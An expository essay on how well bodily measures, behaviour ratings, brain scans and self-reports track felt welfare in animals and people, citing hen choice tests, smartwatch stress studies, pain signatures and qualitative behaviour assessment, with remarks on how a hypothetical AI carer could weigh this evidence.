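The study compared more than 100 measures with the hens' choices, so some will appear linked by chance, and the 2009 paper presents its list as a starting point for further tests. The study also treats the hens' choices as the standard, but a measure unrelated to them might still reveal something the hens could not detect or foresee, such as a slowly developing disease. Corticosterone might have shown no link because it changes so quickly that one blood sample per stay is a poor guide to a bird's usual level.

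Paul, Browne and colleagues, including several members of the team, later ran a similar experiment with 60 new hens, reported in *Assessing animal welfare*. All the hens started in pens of intermediate quality, with a thin layer of shavings and a dust bath. Half then moved to pens with features that most hens like, including deep shavings, a dust bath and high perches, and got treats such as sweetcorn and cheese. The other half lived on wire, with hours of white noise and occasional recordings of barking dogs. At the end, each hen made seven choices between a pen like her current one and a pen like her first. Twenty-two hens from the good pens and seven from the poor ones mostly chose a pen like their current one.

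Hens that preferred their own housing had a slower pulse when held than the other hens did (309 beats a minute versus 329). They also had lower blood glucose after six weeks in the pens, but not after 24. Corticosterone and the ratio of heterophils to lymphocytes did not differ between these groups or between the good and poor pens.

Of the blood measures, only glucose was linked to individual choice in both experiments, and the link did not last in the second. The difference in pulse is less certain. Paul and colleagues made 168 comparisons between preferences and indicators, and the pulse result remains significant after a lenient correction for that number but not after a strict one. The evidence on corticosterone is also mixed, because Paul and colleagues' summary of their group's earlier hen experiments lists lower corticosterone among the signs of preferred housing.

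Paul and colleagues had hoped that different kinds of evidence would agree on a hen's welfare, but the evidence agreed only in part. This could mean that some measures are poor, or that there is no single state that they all measure.

### Comparing bodies with reports

People can say how they feel while researchers measure their physical responses. The standard laboratory method for causing stress is the Trier Social Stress Test, in which a volunteer gives a speech and does mental arithmetic in front of an unresponsive panel. The test reliably raises cortisol. If cortisol tracked felt stress, the people who felt worst would generally have the largest rises.

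Campbell and Ehlert (2012), in *Acute psychosocial stress*, reviewed studies that used the Trier Social Stress Test or a variation of it. Of 358 such studies, 49 met their criteria, which included reporting how bodily and emotional responses were related. Only about a quarter of the 49 found a significant correlation between cortisol and felt stress.

Counting significant results probably makes the link look weaker than it is, because a small study can easily miss a modest correlation. Timing also matters, because people may feel most nervous before or during the speech, while cortisol peaks after it. Campbell and Ehlert suggest differences in methods and differences between people as other possible reasons. Even so, a strong link should have appeared in far more than a quarter of the studies.

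The kind of stress also affects cortisol. *Acute stressors and cortisol responses* (2004) combined 208 laboratory studies and found that demanding tasks raised cortisol if people could not control the outcome or if others might judge them badly. Someone could therefore find a long, tedious task very stressful even though their cortisol changed little.

Smartwatches let researchers compare self-reports with bodily measures in daily life, rather than in short, artificial laboratory tests. In *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025) gave students in the Netherlands a Garmin watch for about three months. Four times a day, the students rated the statement "I feel stressed right now" from 1 to 7. Every three minutes, the watch calculated a stress score from 0 to 100 using heart rate, heart-rate variability and movement.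 For their main analysis, the researchers averaged the watch's scores from the half-hour around each survey.

The watch's stress score hardly matched how stressed the students felt. Among the 730 students in this analysis, the score rose by about half a point out of 100 for each step up in felt stress. In standard units, the link was 0.026, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together perfectly. Time of day made far more difference, with scores about 19 points higher at midday than in the morning. The link also varied between students. Judging from the figures, roughly a third of them tended to have lower scores when they felt more stressed.

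The researchers tried 15 ways of matching the watch data to the surveys, and the link for stress was weak in all of them. The same students' reports and watches agreed more closely on sleep. On nights they rated one point better, the watch recorded about 20 minutes more sleep, and the standardised link was 0.26, ten times that for stress. So the students were not just answering at random, and the watch data had some value.

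Siepe and colleagues suggest, among other explanations for the result on stress, that the watch cannot tell good arousal from bad. Eiko Fried, a member of the team, says in Universiteit Leiden's *Does your smartwatch say you’re stressed?* (2025) that a faster heartbeat could come from fear, excitement, stress or sexual arousal. *Are you stressed or just excited?* supports this explanation. Among 95 students followed for 28 days, the Garmin score was associated with moderate and intense positive emotions, but not with negative ones.

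Bodily stress and felt stress may also differ. Siepe and colleagues cite a study in which people wore the same model of watch after a vaccination. Their heart rates and stress scores stayed high for some time, even in people who reported no side effects. The watch data and the self-reports may both have been accurate, with people's bodies working harder while they felt fine.

Either measure could also be faulty. Garmin does not publish its full formula. More than half of all the scores fell in the range Garmin labels as rest, and the formula appears to cut many scores off at the top of that range. A single question may be too crude to capture the students' stress. The students also gave low ratings, averaging about 2.4 out of 7, which left less variation for the watch scores to match.

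*Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025) found that heart rate had the strongest link with self-reported stress of all the bodily measures, while the Garmin watch's score added little. Heart rate may therefore work better than the score, and the score's weak result does not show that every measure of the heart would do as badly.

### Brain signatures of pain

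Pain is a better test case for bodily measures than stress is, because researchers can control its cause and people broadly agree on what "pain" means. Several groups have looked for a pattern of brain activity that shows how much pain someone is in.

The best-known pattern, the Neurologic Pain Signature, is a map of fixed weights, one for each small part of the brain. A computer multiplies the scanned activity in each part by its weight and adds up the results to estimate pain. *Functional magnetic resonance imaging in neuropathic pain* reports that the signature distinguishes pain from harmless warmth, the expectation of pain and the memory of it. It correctly identified at least 94 per cent of the painful cases and at least 94 per cent of the others. The opioid painkiller remifentanil reduced the signature's response.

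Telling pain from warmth is easier than measuring how much something hurts. According to *Meta-analytic evidence for distinct neural correlates*, the Neurologic Pain Signature tracks the strength of the painful input, while a second signature tracks changes in reported pain that the input does not explain. If worry made an injury hurt more, the extra pain might show up in the second signature but not the first.

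Comparing people is harder still. In one part of *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), 399 people received laser pulses of the same strength, and their average pain ratings ranged from 0.8 to 9.9 out of 10. The pulses may have hurt some people far more than others, or people who felt much the same pain may have used the scale differently. If brain activity rose with the ratings, that would be some evidence that the pain itself differed.

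*Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity* (Hoeppli, Nahman-Averbuch and colleagues, 2022) studied 101 people and found no single brain area whose activity was significantly related to how much pain they said they felt. Zhang and colleagues think studies of this size are too small. They later combined six sets of scans from 1,046 people and trained a computer model to predict pain ratings. In healthy people, the correlation between predicted and reported pain ranged from 0.20 to 0.56, depending on the data, so the model accounted for between 4 and about 31 per cent of the differences between people.

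Brain activity therefore gives some information about who feels more pain, but far too little to justify overruling a person's own report. If a patient reports severe pain and the model predicts mild pain, the model could easily be wrong.

Scans may be more useful for following one person over time. Tiemann, Bott and colleagues (2026), in *Neural encoding of pain is robust within but unstable between individuals*, recorded the brain's electrical activity through the scalp using electroencephalography (EEG). They gave 161 people 80 brief laser pulses each, asked for a pain rating after every pulse, and repeated the session about four weeks later. They then tested whether the patterns held in another 111 people.

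The patterns that distinguished more sensitive people from less sensitive people held up when the same people returned for a second session, but predicted essentially nothing in the new group. The patterns that followed moment-to-moment changes within one person held up in both cases. These patterns were weak, explaining about 8 per cent of the variation in a person's ratings of equally strong pulses. Brain activity explained about a quarter of the change in a person's average rating between the two sessions, but the researchers could not check this in the new group, which had attended only once.

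Other features of the EEG may do better at comparing people. Zhang, Geng and Hu (2025), in *Neural variability reliably encodes interindividual differences in the perception of pain intensity*, analysed six sets of recordings from 633 people. People's ability to tell stronger pain from weaker pain was related to how much their brain activity varied over time, and this link appeared in several of the sets. But someone can be good at telling two pains apart without finding either especially bad, so the link does not show who is in more pain.

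### When body and report disagree

Suppose a man says he is relaxed while his watch shows high stress. The watch may be wrong because of a poor sensor or a bad formula. The man may not have noticed how tense he is, or may not want to admit it. Or both may be right, if he is happily absorbed in a game or his body is responding to a vaccine. *Measuring Perceived Stress in Healthy Adults in Daily Life* treats bodily and felt stress as related but distinct processes that unfold over different periods, so accurate measurements of the two can differ.

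These possibilities need different checks. A second device could reveal a faulty sensor. Repeating the question later, in private, might bring out something he was unwilling to say. If the reading and his answer both stay the same, the next step is to find out what his body is responding to. That matters for his health, but it is not a reason to tell him that he feels stressed.

A superintelligent carer could remove many sources of error by taking readings constantly, allowing for meals, exercise and the time of day, and learning what is normal for each person. But cortisol can rise with both dread and delight, so measuring it more precisely would not show which one caused a rise. Brain activity might distinguish them, but the carer would first need people's reports to learn which patterns go with which feelings.

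A woman who says she is content but has persistently high cortisol might be unhappy and unwilling to say so. She might also be training hard for a race, or have a pituitary tumour that makes her adrenal glands overproduce the hormone. The carer should find out which, and should send her to a doctor if it suspects a tumour, even if she is content.

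## Rating an animal's demeanour

A fast heartbeat can come from fear or delight. An observer may be able to tell which, because a cowering dog looks different from one bounding up to its owner. Qualitative behaviour assessment turns impressions like these into numbers. Françoise Wemelsfelder, an animal scientist in Edinburgh, and her colleagues introduced it in 2000.

### The whole animal

Behaviour scientists usually record what an animal does, such as how often it walks or grunts. Wemelsfelder is interested in how the animal does it. A pig could take the same number of steps around its pen in a relaxed, curious way or in a tense, agitated way. In *How animals communicate quality of life* (Wemelsfelder, 2007), she argues that this manner belongs to the whole animal and that people can observe it directly.

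One of Wemelsfelder's examples is a photograph of an ape or monkey with its mouth open in a grin. The grin usually signals a mixture of fear and anger, but people tend to mistake it for friendly laughter. She thinks they would be much less likely to do so if they saw how the animal moved and what was going on around it. Another example comes from her early experiments, reported in *The spontaneous qualitative assessment of behavioural expressions in pigs* (Wemelsfelder, Hunter and colleagues, 2000). Observers described some pigs as confident because they walked straight up to a person, and others because they ignored the person and strolled around the pen, so no single action would have identified both.

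Many scientists suspect that observers project the demeanour onto the animal. Wemelsfelder replies that all recording of behaviour requires judgement, even deciding when a movement starts and stops. She sees no reason to think that dividing an animal's behaviour into separate movements is objective while observing the animal as a whole is subjective.

This is a good defence of recording demeanour, but Wemelsfelder also claims that body language shows what it is like to be the animal, which is harder to establish. Observers might be right that a pig is moving tensely even if it feels nothing, which Dawkins warns is possible. Researchers can use the method without settling whether the animal feels anything.

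### Letting observers choose the words

The original procedure, free-choice profiling, comes from food science. In *Assessing the ‘whole animal’* (Wemelsfelder, Hunter and colleagues, 2001), nine graduate students with no experience of observing pigs watched ten pigs meet a person sitting in a pen, one pig at a time. The students wrote down the words they thought best described each pig's manner. Three weeks later, each student watched ten new pigs and scored them on the words that student had chosen, by marking a 12.5 cm line that ran from "minimum" to "maximum".

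Since every student had a different list, the researchers could not simply average the scores. They used generalised Procrustes analysis, which compares patterns of scores. It treats each observer's scores as a map on which pigs with similar scores lie close together, and then fits the maps to one another:

- It moves all the maps to a common centre, because some observers mark higher on the line than others.
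- It rotates or flips each map, because observers may use different words for the same difference between pigs.
- It stretches or shrinks each map, because some observers use more of the line than others.

These steps keep the relative distances between the pigs on each map. The computer repeats the rotation and scaling until the fit stops improving, and the average of the maps is the consensus. In an example from the 2000 paper, one observer scores four pigs on "friendly" and "confident", and another scores them on "assertive" and "relaxed". After the rotation, "friendly" lines up with "relaxed", and "confident" with "assertive".

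Procrustes analysis finds some consensus in any data, so researchers shuffle the scores at random and run it again for comparison. In the students' first scoring session, the consensus accounted for 81 per cent of the variation, compared with an average of 62 per cent for shuffled scores. The students' agreement was real, but much of the 81 per cent would have appeared even with random scores.

The students' words also matched well. The pigs differed most in how confident or timid they seemed, and next in how excitable or relaxed. When the students scored videos of the same session a week later, their new scores correlated with the old ones at between 0.88 and 0.99. The researchers accidentally showed one pig's clip twice in a row. None of the students noticed, and they gave the pig almost the same scores both times.

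### Fixed lists

Free-choice profiling needs several people to watch the same animals, which is impractical for a farm inspector working alone. With a fixed list, every observer scores the animals on the same terms. Researchers then usually apply principal component analysis, which finds the combination of terms that accounts for the most variation in the scores. It then finds a second combination, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most remaining variation.

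Suppose three observers use four terms to rate three pigs. Pig A is dozing, pig B is rooting in straw and pig C is racing around the pen. The scores are in millimetres along the line.

| Observer | Pig | Content | Tense | Lively | Calm | Content − tense | Lively − calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 60 | 60 | 30 | 90 | 0 | −60 |
| 1 | B | 90 | 30 | 75 | 45 | 60 | 30 |
| 1 | C | 30 | 90 | 75 | 45 | −60 | 30 |
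| 2 | A | 50 | 70 | 30 | 90 | −20 | −60 |
| 2 | B | 80 | 40 | 75 | 45 | 40 | 30 |
| 2 | C | 20 | 100 | 75 | 45 | −80 | 30 |
| 3 | A | 70 | 50 | 30 | 90 | 20 | −60 |
| 3 | B | 50 | 70 | 75 | 45 | −20 | 30 |
| 3 | C | 90 | 30 | 75 | 45 | 60 | 30 |

In these invented scores, "tense" falls by exactly as much as "content" rises, and "calm" falls by exactly as much as "lively" rises. The analysis can therefore replace the four terms with two components without losing information. Content minus tense accounts for 55 per cent of the variation, and lively minus calm for the other 45 per cent. A researcher would probably call these components valence and arousal, but those names are an interpretation, since the analysis shows only which scores rise and fall together.

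The observers agree completely about arousal, but not about valence. Observers 1 and 2 think pig C is the worst off, while observer 3 thinks it is having fun. Kendall's W measures agreement on a scale from 0 to 1. To calculate it for valence, we rank the pigs from 1 (lowest) to 3 for each observer and add up each pig's ranks, which gives 6 for pig A, 7 for B and 5 for C. If the observers had agreed fully, the totals would have been 3, 6 and 9. The squared distances of the actual totals from their average of 6 add up to 2. Full agreement would give 18, so W is 2/18, or about 0.11, for valence and 1 for arousal.

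Averaging the observers' scores would give pig C a valence of about −27, which suggests mild discomfort. None of the observers thought that.

### Welfare Quality

Welfare Quality, a European research project that began in 2004, developed standard ways to assess the welfare of cattle, pigs and poultry on farms. Most of its measures record problems such as lameness and injuries. Qualitative Behaviour Assessment (QBA) is the only one that assesses positive emotional states.

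The assessor watches the animals for up to 20 minutes, from as many as eight places on the farm. They then mark 20 terms, such as "content", "playful" and "bored", for the group as a whole. A formula turns the marks into a score:

QBA score = constant + *w*₁*N*₁ + *w*₂*N*₂ + … + *w*₂₀*N*₂₀

Each *N* is one term's mark in millimetres, and each *w* is that term's fixed weight. The weights came from expert opinion and principal component analysis of small data sets, one covering 17 German farms and three assessors. *Literature review of the use of Qualitative Behaviour Assessment* (2026) warns that these results may not apply elsewhere and recommends revising the system with the much larger data sets now available.

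The review covers 193 studies that used fixed lists, 112 of them as part of Welfare Quality. Forty-nine relied on a single observer. Of the 115 or so that used more than one, only 43 reported checking beforehand that the observers agreed. Ninety-three used principal component analysis, but only 15 reported checking that their data suited it. Poor reporting does not make the scores wrong, but if different people scored two farms and no agreement check was reported, readers cannot tell whether the animals differed or only the assessors did.

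The time of the visit also affects the scores. *Intra-day variation of Qualitative Behaviour Assessment outcomes in dairy cattle* (Gutmann, Schwed and colleagues, 2015) found that indoor cows' scores differed between early morning, late morning and early afternoon.

### Agreement between observers

Real observers, like the invented ones, often agree more about arousal than about valence. In *Validation of Qualitative Behaviour Assessment for Dairy Cows at Pasture*, Aubé, Mialon and colleagues (2024) had five people use the Welfare Quality list to rate 20 one-minute videos four times each. Agreement (Kendall's W) was above 0.7 for arousal but between 0.4 and 0.7 for valence. In an earlier test on indoor cows, the values were 0.46 and 0.38. Aubé and colleagues suggest that activity is easier to judge because it is visible, while mood takes more interpretation. The lower agreement on valence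 is a serious weakness for Welfare Quality, because its score mainly reflects valence.

The observers had spent only about an hour and a half learning QBA, so better training might help, and so might clearer definitions. In *A systematic approach to defining and verifying descriptors* (Ibach, Chou and colleagues, 2024), ten pig experts met for four hours to define 20 terms for sows. They found it hard to say what a happy sow looks like, and ran out of time before agreeing on "happy", "content" and "enjoying". The researchers drafted those three definitions, and the experts later approved them by vote. Five of the experts then rated 12 videos, and their agreement (Kendall's W) was 0.91 for valence and 0.66 for arousal. Other assessors might not agree as closely, since these five had helped write the definitions. The researchers had also chosen videos showing a wide range of behaviour, which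 made the sows easier to rank.

Observers can also agree with one another and be wrong. Fleming, Clarke and colleagues (2016), in *The contribution of qualitative behavioural assessment to appraisal of livestock welfare*, describe a study in which students unfamiliar with farm animals agreed with one another about cattle more than experienced assessors did. In a study of dogs by Munch, Thomas and colleagues (2019), novices similarly agreed among themselves "but not always with experts", in the words of its title.

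Wemelsfelder and her colleagues accept that trainers could teach observers to share a mistaken reading. They point out that the students in their 2001 experiment had no training and chose their own words, so the agreement probably came from something in the pigs. That is a good reason to think the students were responding to real differences in how the pigs moved, but it does not show that they interpreted those differences correctly. People can share a misreading without training, as they do with the grinning ape.

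### Agreement with other evidence

A better test is to change how an animal feels and see whether observers notice. Rutherford, Donald and colleagues (2012) did this in *Qualitative Behavioural Assessment of emotionality in pigs*. They injected young pigs with either salt water or azaperone, a drug farmers use to reduce stress and aggression, and filmed the pigs alone in an unfamiliar pen or on a raised, cross-shaped platform. Twelve observers who knew nothing about the injections scored one-minute clips. In both settings, they rated the drugged pigs as more confident and curious, and less nervous.

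The researchers also learned more from the scores than they would have from counting movement. More active pigs scored as more confident but also as more agitated, so activity alone could not show whether a pig was exploring happily or trying to escape.

The experiment shows that observers can detect the drug's effects from demeanour alone. It is weaker evidence that they detected a change in feeling, because that conclusion assumes the drug made the pigs less anxious. Azaperone acts on the dopamine system, which Berridge's experiments linked more to wanting than to liking. The drug might have changed how the pigs moved and what they pursued without making them feel much better.

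Pain is a more direct test, since few people doubt that surgery without pain relief hurts. *Qualitative behaviour assessment captures the effects of acute pain on emotional expressivity* reports an experiment that randomly assigned 69 beef calves to surgical castration or a control group. As the title indicates, the ratings detected effects of the pain.

Aubé and colleagues compared the demeanour of one herd in the morning, in the afternoon and while people herded the cows in for milking. The cows scored worst on valence during the herding, and their score was worse when more of them trotted (a correlation of −0.71). But the observers could see the herding and may have expected the cows to dislike it. One observer also both counted the trotting and rated the mood on the same 16 occasions, so the correlation may show only that this person took trotting as a sign of distress.

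Links between demeanour ratings and bodily measures are little help in judging valence, because those measures mostly reflect arousal. Fleming and colleagues describe studies in which faster heart rates and higher temperatures were found both in sheep that observers called alert and anxious and in sheep that they called alert and curious.

In a large comparison of 43 dairy farms, Andreasen and colleagues found no correlation between QBA scores and the other Welfare Quality results. Fleming and colleagues object that a single observer did all the ratings and that most of the farms were good, which left little variation for the scores to match. These are fair points, but many of the farms inspectors visit will also be fairly similar, and often only one inspector will go.

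### When observers know too much

Observers usually know something about the animals they are rating, and this can change what they see. Tuyttens, de Graaf and colleagues (2014), in *Observer bias in animal behaviour research*, showed veterinary students the same footage of hens twice, slightly altered so that the students would not recognise it. The students saw more positive emotions and fewer negative ones when told the hens lived on an organic farm than when told the farm was conventional. The size of the difference was related to the students' opinions of the two kinds of farm.

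For *The effect of perceived environmental background on qualitative assessments of pig behaviour*, Wemelsfelder, Nevison and Lawrence (2009) filmed 15 pigs and superimposed each one on an indoor and an outdoor background. Sixteen observers, who believed they were watching 30 different pigs, rated the pigs as more confident and content against the outdoor background. The background had no significant effect on how playful or bored the pigs seemed.

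Fleming and colleagues reply that the pigs ranked in much the same order whichever background they had. If one pig looked more nervous than another indoors, it usually did outdoors too. QBA can therefore still be used to compare animals in the same surroundings. But Welfare Quality uses it to compare farms, which often have different surroundings. If an inspector believes organic hens are happier and rates them accordingly, the scores will seem to confirm that belief.

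Expectations distort simple counts as well. In the same class, students scored cattle as panting harder when Tuyttens and colleagues told them that the day was 5°C hotter than it was. Fleming and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who expected flatworms to be active counted twice as many head turns as people who did not. Bias is therefore a reason to hide the housing and treatment from observers whenever possible, rather than a reason to single out QBA. Tuyttens, Stadig and colleagues note in *Opinion of applied ethologists on expectation bias* (2016) that researchers in the field rarely do this.

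People often misread a dog's emotions (Arizona State University, *Think you understand your dog?*, 2025), though owners may assume that they know their own animals too well to do so. The animal welfare scientist Holly Molinaro filmed her father with his dog, Oliver, in pleasant and unpleasant situations, then edited some clips so that Oliver seemed to be reacting to something else. Science News' *You might be reading your dog's moods wrong* explains that the situation strongly influenced viewers' judgement. They thought Oliver was happy when he seemed to be reacting to his lead, but upset when the same movements seemed to be a reaction to a vacuum cleaner.

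This complicates Wemelsfelder's advice to watch animals in their surroundings. Context can correct a mistake about a grin, but it can also lead people to judge the situation and hardly look at the animal. The viewer's mood also affects ratings. *When you’re happy, your dog might look sad* (Arizona State University, 2025) describes a later experiment in which people in a good mood tended to rate dogs as sadder, and people in a bad mood rated them as happier.

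### Software that learns from people

Software could monitor animals all day and would apply the same rule to every farm. But developers usually train it on pictures or videos that people have labelled. *AI for One Welfare* (2025) points out that if the labels are unreliable, the software will be too. Software trained on the students' ratings might learn to rate hens as happier whenever it detected signs of an organic farm.

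*A deep neural network to assess spontaneous pain from mouse facial expressions* (Tuttle and colleagues, 2018) describes software trained on thousands of photographs that people had scored for signs such as narrowed eyes. The software could tell "pain" from "no pain" with about 94 per cent accuracy, but this mostly measures how well it reproduced human scores. Even software that matched those scores perfectly would miss any sign of pain that people overlook.

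Developers could instead label each video by what had happened to the animal, such as whether it had just had surgery or a painkiller, so that the labels would not depend on anyone's reading of its face. However, the software might learn to detect a shaved patch or the after-effects of an anaesthetic rather than pain, so developers would have to test it on animals in pain for other reasons.

General-purpose AI models need less special training. In a small trial, *AI for One Welfare* tested whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, could tell clean cows from dirty ones. Half the pictures showed dirty cows, so guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time. At best, the model was right 71 per cent of the time for hind legs and 52 per cent for udders, and it called too many cows dirty. Newer models are much more capable and would probably do better. Mood is harder for any model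 to judge, because people can't check whether a cow is content the way they can check whether its leg is dirty.

### Human faces

With people, researchers can compare a face with what the person says they feel. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed this evidence in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* and concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but not reliably enough for an observer to infer the emotion from the face alone. Adults scowl only about 30 per cent of the time when they are angry, and they also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache.

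Context affects how people read human faces, as it does when they read dogs. Faunalytics' *People Judge Dog Emotions By Situations, Not Signals* gives the example of the same expression looking like disgust next to a dirty nappy and like sadness in a graveyard. Software that reads emotions from faces often learns from posed expressions or from strangers' guesses about photographs. It may therefore be good at predicting what strangers would say about a face but much worse at detecting what the person feels. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned AI that infers emotions from people's faces or voices in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

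### Patients who cannot speak

Nurses and relatives often have to judge the pain of people who cannot describe it. On one common scale for advanced dementia, which Warden, Hurley and Volicer published in 2003, the carer gives 0 to 2 points for each item on a short fixed list: breathing, distressed sounds, facial expression, body language and how hard the patient is to console. A high score shows that something is probably wrong, but a frightened or lonely patient might score as high as one in pain.

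Researchers can test the accuracy of such judgements by studying patients who can answer. Desbiens and Mueller-Rizner (2000), in *How well do surrogates assess the pain of seriously ill patients?*, compared patients' reports with the judgements of their relatives and friends. The relatives and friends correctly judged whether the patient was in pain about 73 per cent of the time, but correctly judged how bad it was only 53 per cent of the time. They may do worse with patients who cannot speak, since they can no longer draw on what the patient has told them.

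Newborn babies cannot provide this check, so Slater and colleagues (2008) compared the behaviour and brain activity of 12 babies during routine blood tests from the heel in *How Well Do Clinical Pain Assessment Tools Reflect Pain in Infants?* Babies with stronger brain responses generally scored higher on a standard pain scale, but some showed a brain response without any change in their faces. Although a brain response does not prove that a baby felt pain, a calm face is poor evidence that a baby feels none.

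Carers should first check that a patient who seems unable to communicate really cannot, because doctors sometimes get this wrong. If a patient has lost the ability to speak, it helps to know how they used to look when they were in pain or enjoying themselves. A superintelligent carer could learn this by watching someone for years and asking how she felt. It might find that she scowls when she reads and goes quiet when she is angry. If a stroke later left her unable to speak, that record would be a better guide than any general rule about scowls. But the carer would have to allow for changes in her face, since a stroke can paralyse one side of it.

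## What self-report adds and where it errs

A carer can learn what a woman's scowl means by asking her how she feels. Researchers who study goats can compare a goat's ear position with its heart rate, but they cannot ask the goat how it feels or observe the feeling directly, so they have to validate their indicators in some other way.

### Validation without access to the feeling

The philosopher Heather Browning (2023) proposes a four-step method in *Validating Indicators of Subjective Animal Welfare*. It relies on distinguishing things that change an animal's welfare, such as food and company, from things that result from the change, such as cries and hormone levels. Both can serve as indicators of welfare.

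1. Assume that one indicator goes with better or worse welfare, and have a good reason for the assumption that does not come from the experiment itself.
2. Test whether an indicator of the other kind changes along with it. A researcher who starts from a cause looks for an effect, and one who starts from an effect looks for a cause.
3. Repeat the test from a different starting assumption.
4. Use the indicators that pass to test new ones.

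Browning illustrates the method with an experiment on goats by Briefer and colleagues. They assumed that a goat is better off when it can reach food than when it can only see it, and better off with other goats than alone. They then looked for changes in the goats' ears, calls and heart rates. If a goat makes a certain call both when food is out of reach and when it is alone, the call probably isn't just a sign of hunger.

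Repeating the test makes the method convincing. Suppose each starting assumption has a one in five chance of making a bad indicator look good. If the errors are independent, three tests would all mislead the researcher only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three have the same flaw, the risk stays at 20 per cent.

The goat experiment shows how tests could share a flaw. Unreachable food and isolation might both agitate a goat, so a faster heartbeat could pass both tests even if it indicated arousal rather than unhappiness. To rule this out, a researcher also needs to measure heartbeat in a situation that is exciting but pleasant.

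In *Assessing Measures of Animal Welfare*, Browning considers the worry that scientists can only check such measures against one another. She replies that when several measures change together, a change in welfare may still be the best explanation. Even if no measure is certain, researchers can rank them by how well they have done in these checks.

Human self-reports can help with the fourth step. Browning cites a proposal by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp to take drugs that make people say they feel happier or sadder, give them to animals with brains similar to ours, and see which behaviours change. If a drug that people find cheering also makes rats play more, that is some evidence that play is a sign of joy.

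### Why other measures depend on speech

Panksepp's proposal works only if what people say about their feelings is reasonably reliable. Much other research makes the same assumption, which suggests an argument against ignoring what people say:

1. A hormone level, posture or pattern of brain activity is evidence of a feeling only if there is some reason to connect the two.
2. In people, researchers make most of these connections by asking how they feel.
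3. Much of the case for reading feelings from animals' bodies and behaviour carries these human connections over to animals.
4. If human reports were not evidence of feelings, these connections would lose much of their support.
5. A carer that dismisses human reports therefore has less reason to trust its other measures.

*Towards a comparative science of emotion* (Paul, Sher and colleagues, 2020) calls verbal report the gold standard for measuring emotion in healthy adults, but notes that some people lie, misremember or describe their feelings badly. Models that predict pain from brain scans also depend on self-report, because researchers trained them on people's own pain ratings.

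For the third premise, *Bridging the Gap* (Mendl, Neville and Paul, 2022) describes how scientists borrow from human research, including concepts such as fear, bodily signs that accompany reported feelings, and situations in which people tend to report those feelings. One example is the judgement bias test, which grew out of the finding that people who report negative feelings tend to interpret ambiguous situations pessimistically. In a typical version, a rat learns that one tone means food and another means something unpleasant. The researcher then plays a tone in between and records whether the rat acts as if it expects food.

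The argument counts against dismissing self-reports in general, but a carer can still doubt a particular one. If a thousand people say they are in pain when a certain brain pattern appears, and one man with the pattern says he is not, their reports give the carer a reason to ask him again.

Self-report might be unnecessary if other indicators agree. Paul and Mendl (2025), in *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, favour a definition of emotion that does not use reports. Under this definition, an animal is in a positive state when it gets something it will work for (a reward) and in a negative state when it encounters something it will work to escape or avoid (a punisher). Researchers can then see which bodily changes accompany each state.

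Researchers can also assume that animals feel good when something would have helped their ancestors survive and bad when it would have threatened them. This requires knowing the species well. Male emperor penguins, for example, fast for long periods as part of their yearly cycle and may not suffer from hunger as people would.

These approaches weaken the third premise because they provide some evidence that does not depend on speech, but they don't replace speech. An animal may work for something it does not enjoy, as Berridge's research on "wanting" and "liking" suggests. Paul and Mendl also accept that their definition leaves open whether the animal consciously feels anything.

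The indicators did not all agree in the hen experiments, and even if they had, they might have been tracking something other than a feeling. Research on consciousness has a similar problem. Bayne, Seth and colleagues, in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, suggest a framework for validating tests across different kinds of creature. Brown, Paul and Birch, in *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*, describe its strategy as taking every test that looks plausible, seeing which results match, and using them to improve the set. They point out that researchers still have to decide where to start.

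A human scientist could start with her own experience. She knows what pain feels like and can notice that it makes her wince. An AI carer might have no feelings, or feelings very different from ours, so it could not use itself for comparison. It would have even more reason than a human scientist to rely on what people say.

### What people can tell a carer

A choice test shows which of the available options someone takes. People can also talk about things that the test leaves out:

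- The past. A patient who is calm now can say that she lay awake frightened on her first night in hospital.
- The distant future. A man with early dementia can say where he wants to live when he is no longer able to decide.
- Options they have never tried. A woman who has always lived in an institution can ask for a flat of her own. Arey's sows could not ask for straw, so they had to wait until the researchers thought of it.
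- Reasons. A tenant can explain that he took the smaller room because it was quieter. Researchers needed several experiments to suggest that sows had picked a narrow stall for its cover.
- Objections to the question. A woman who has to choose between two nursing homes can say that she wants to stay in her own house.
- Other people's welfare. A man can say that he is fine but his neighbour has not eaten for two days.

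Behaviour sometimes gives clues to these things. A calf that avoids a pen may remember something unpleasant there, and a sow that rests outside every crate may dislike them all. But the observer has to guess what an animal's behaviour means, whereas a carer can ask a person what they mean.

People's reports about themselves can be wrong. Browning distinguishes a valid measure, which responds to the right thing, from an accurate one, which gets close to the true value. Her example is someone who guesses the outdoor temperature from how warm they feel. The guess changes with the temperature but may be about 5°C out. Self-reports can also be valid but inaccurate, and the size of the error depends on what people are reporting.

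### Memory and forecasting

Memory can give too much weight to how an experience ended. In *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003), Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman studied 682 patients having a camera examination of the bowel. For a randomly chosen group, doctors left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three minutes at the end, which was uncomfortable but usually hurt less than the earlier part of the examination. Patients given this extra time later rated the whole procedure slightly less unpleasant than the others did, at 4.4 versus 4.9 out of 10.

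A carer who relied only on patients' memories might therefore add discomfort to their treatment. Asking patients during the procedure would give a better record of how it felt. The memory still matters, because a patient has to live with it and may refuse the next examination if the memory is bad enough.

People's forecasts of their own happiness can be even less accurate. Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert (2003), in *Location, Location, Location*, studied students whose American university assigned them to houses by lottery. The students expected to be much happier in the houses they liked than in those they did not. A year later, students in the two kinds of house were about equally happy.

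People also misjudge life with an illness. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005), Riis and colleagues compared 49 people receiving dialysis for kidney failure with 49 healthy people. For a week, a handheld computer prompted them to rate their mood at intervals throughout the day. The two groups' average moods were similar, but the healthy people expected they would feel much worse on dialysis. The patients overestimated how much happier they would have been without kidney disease.

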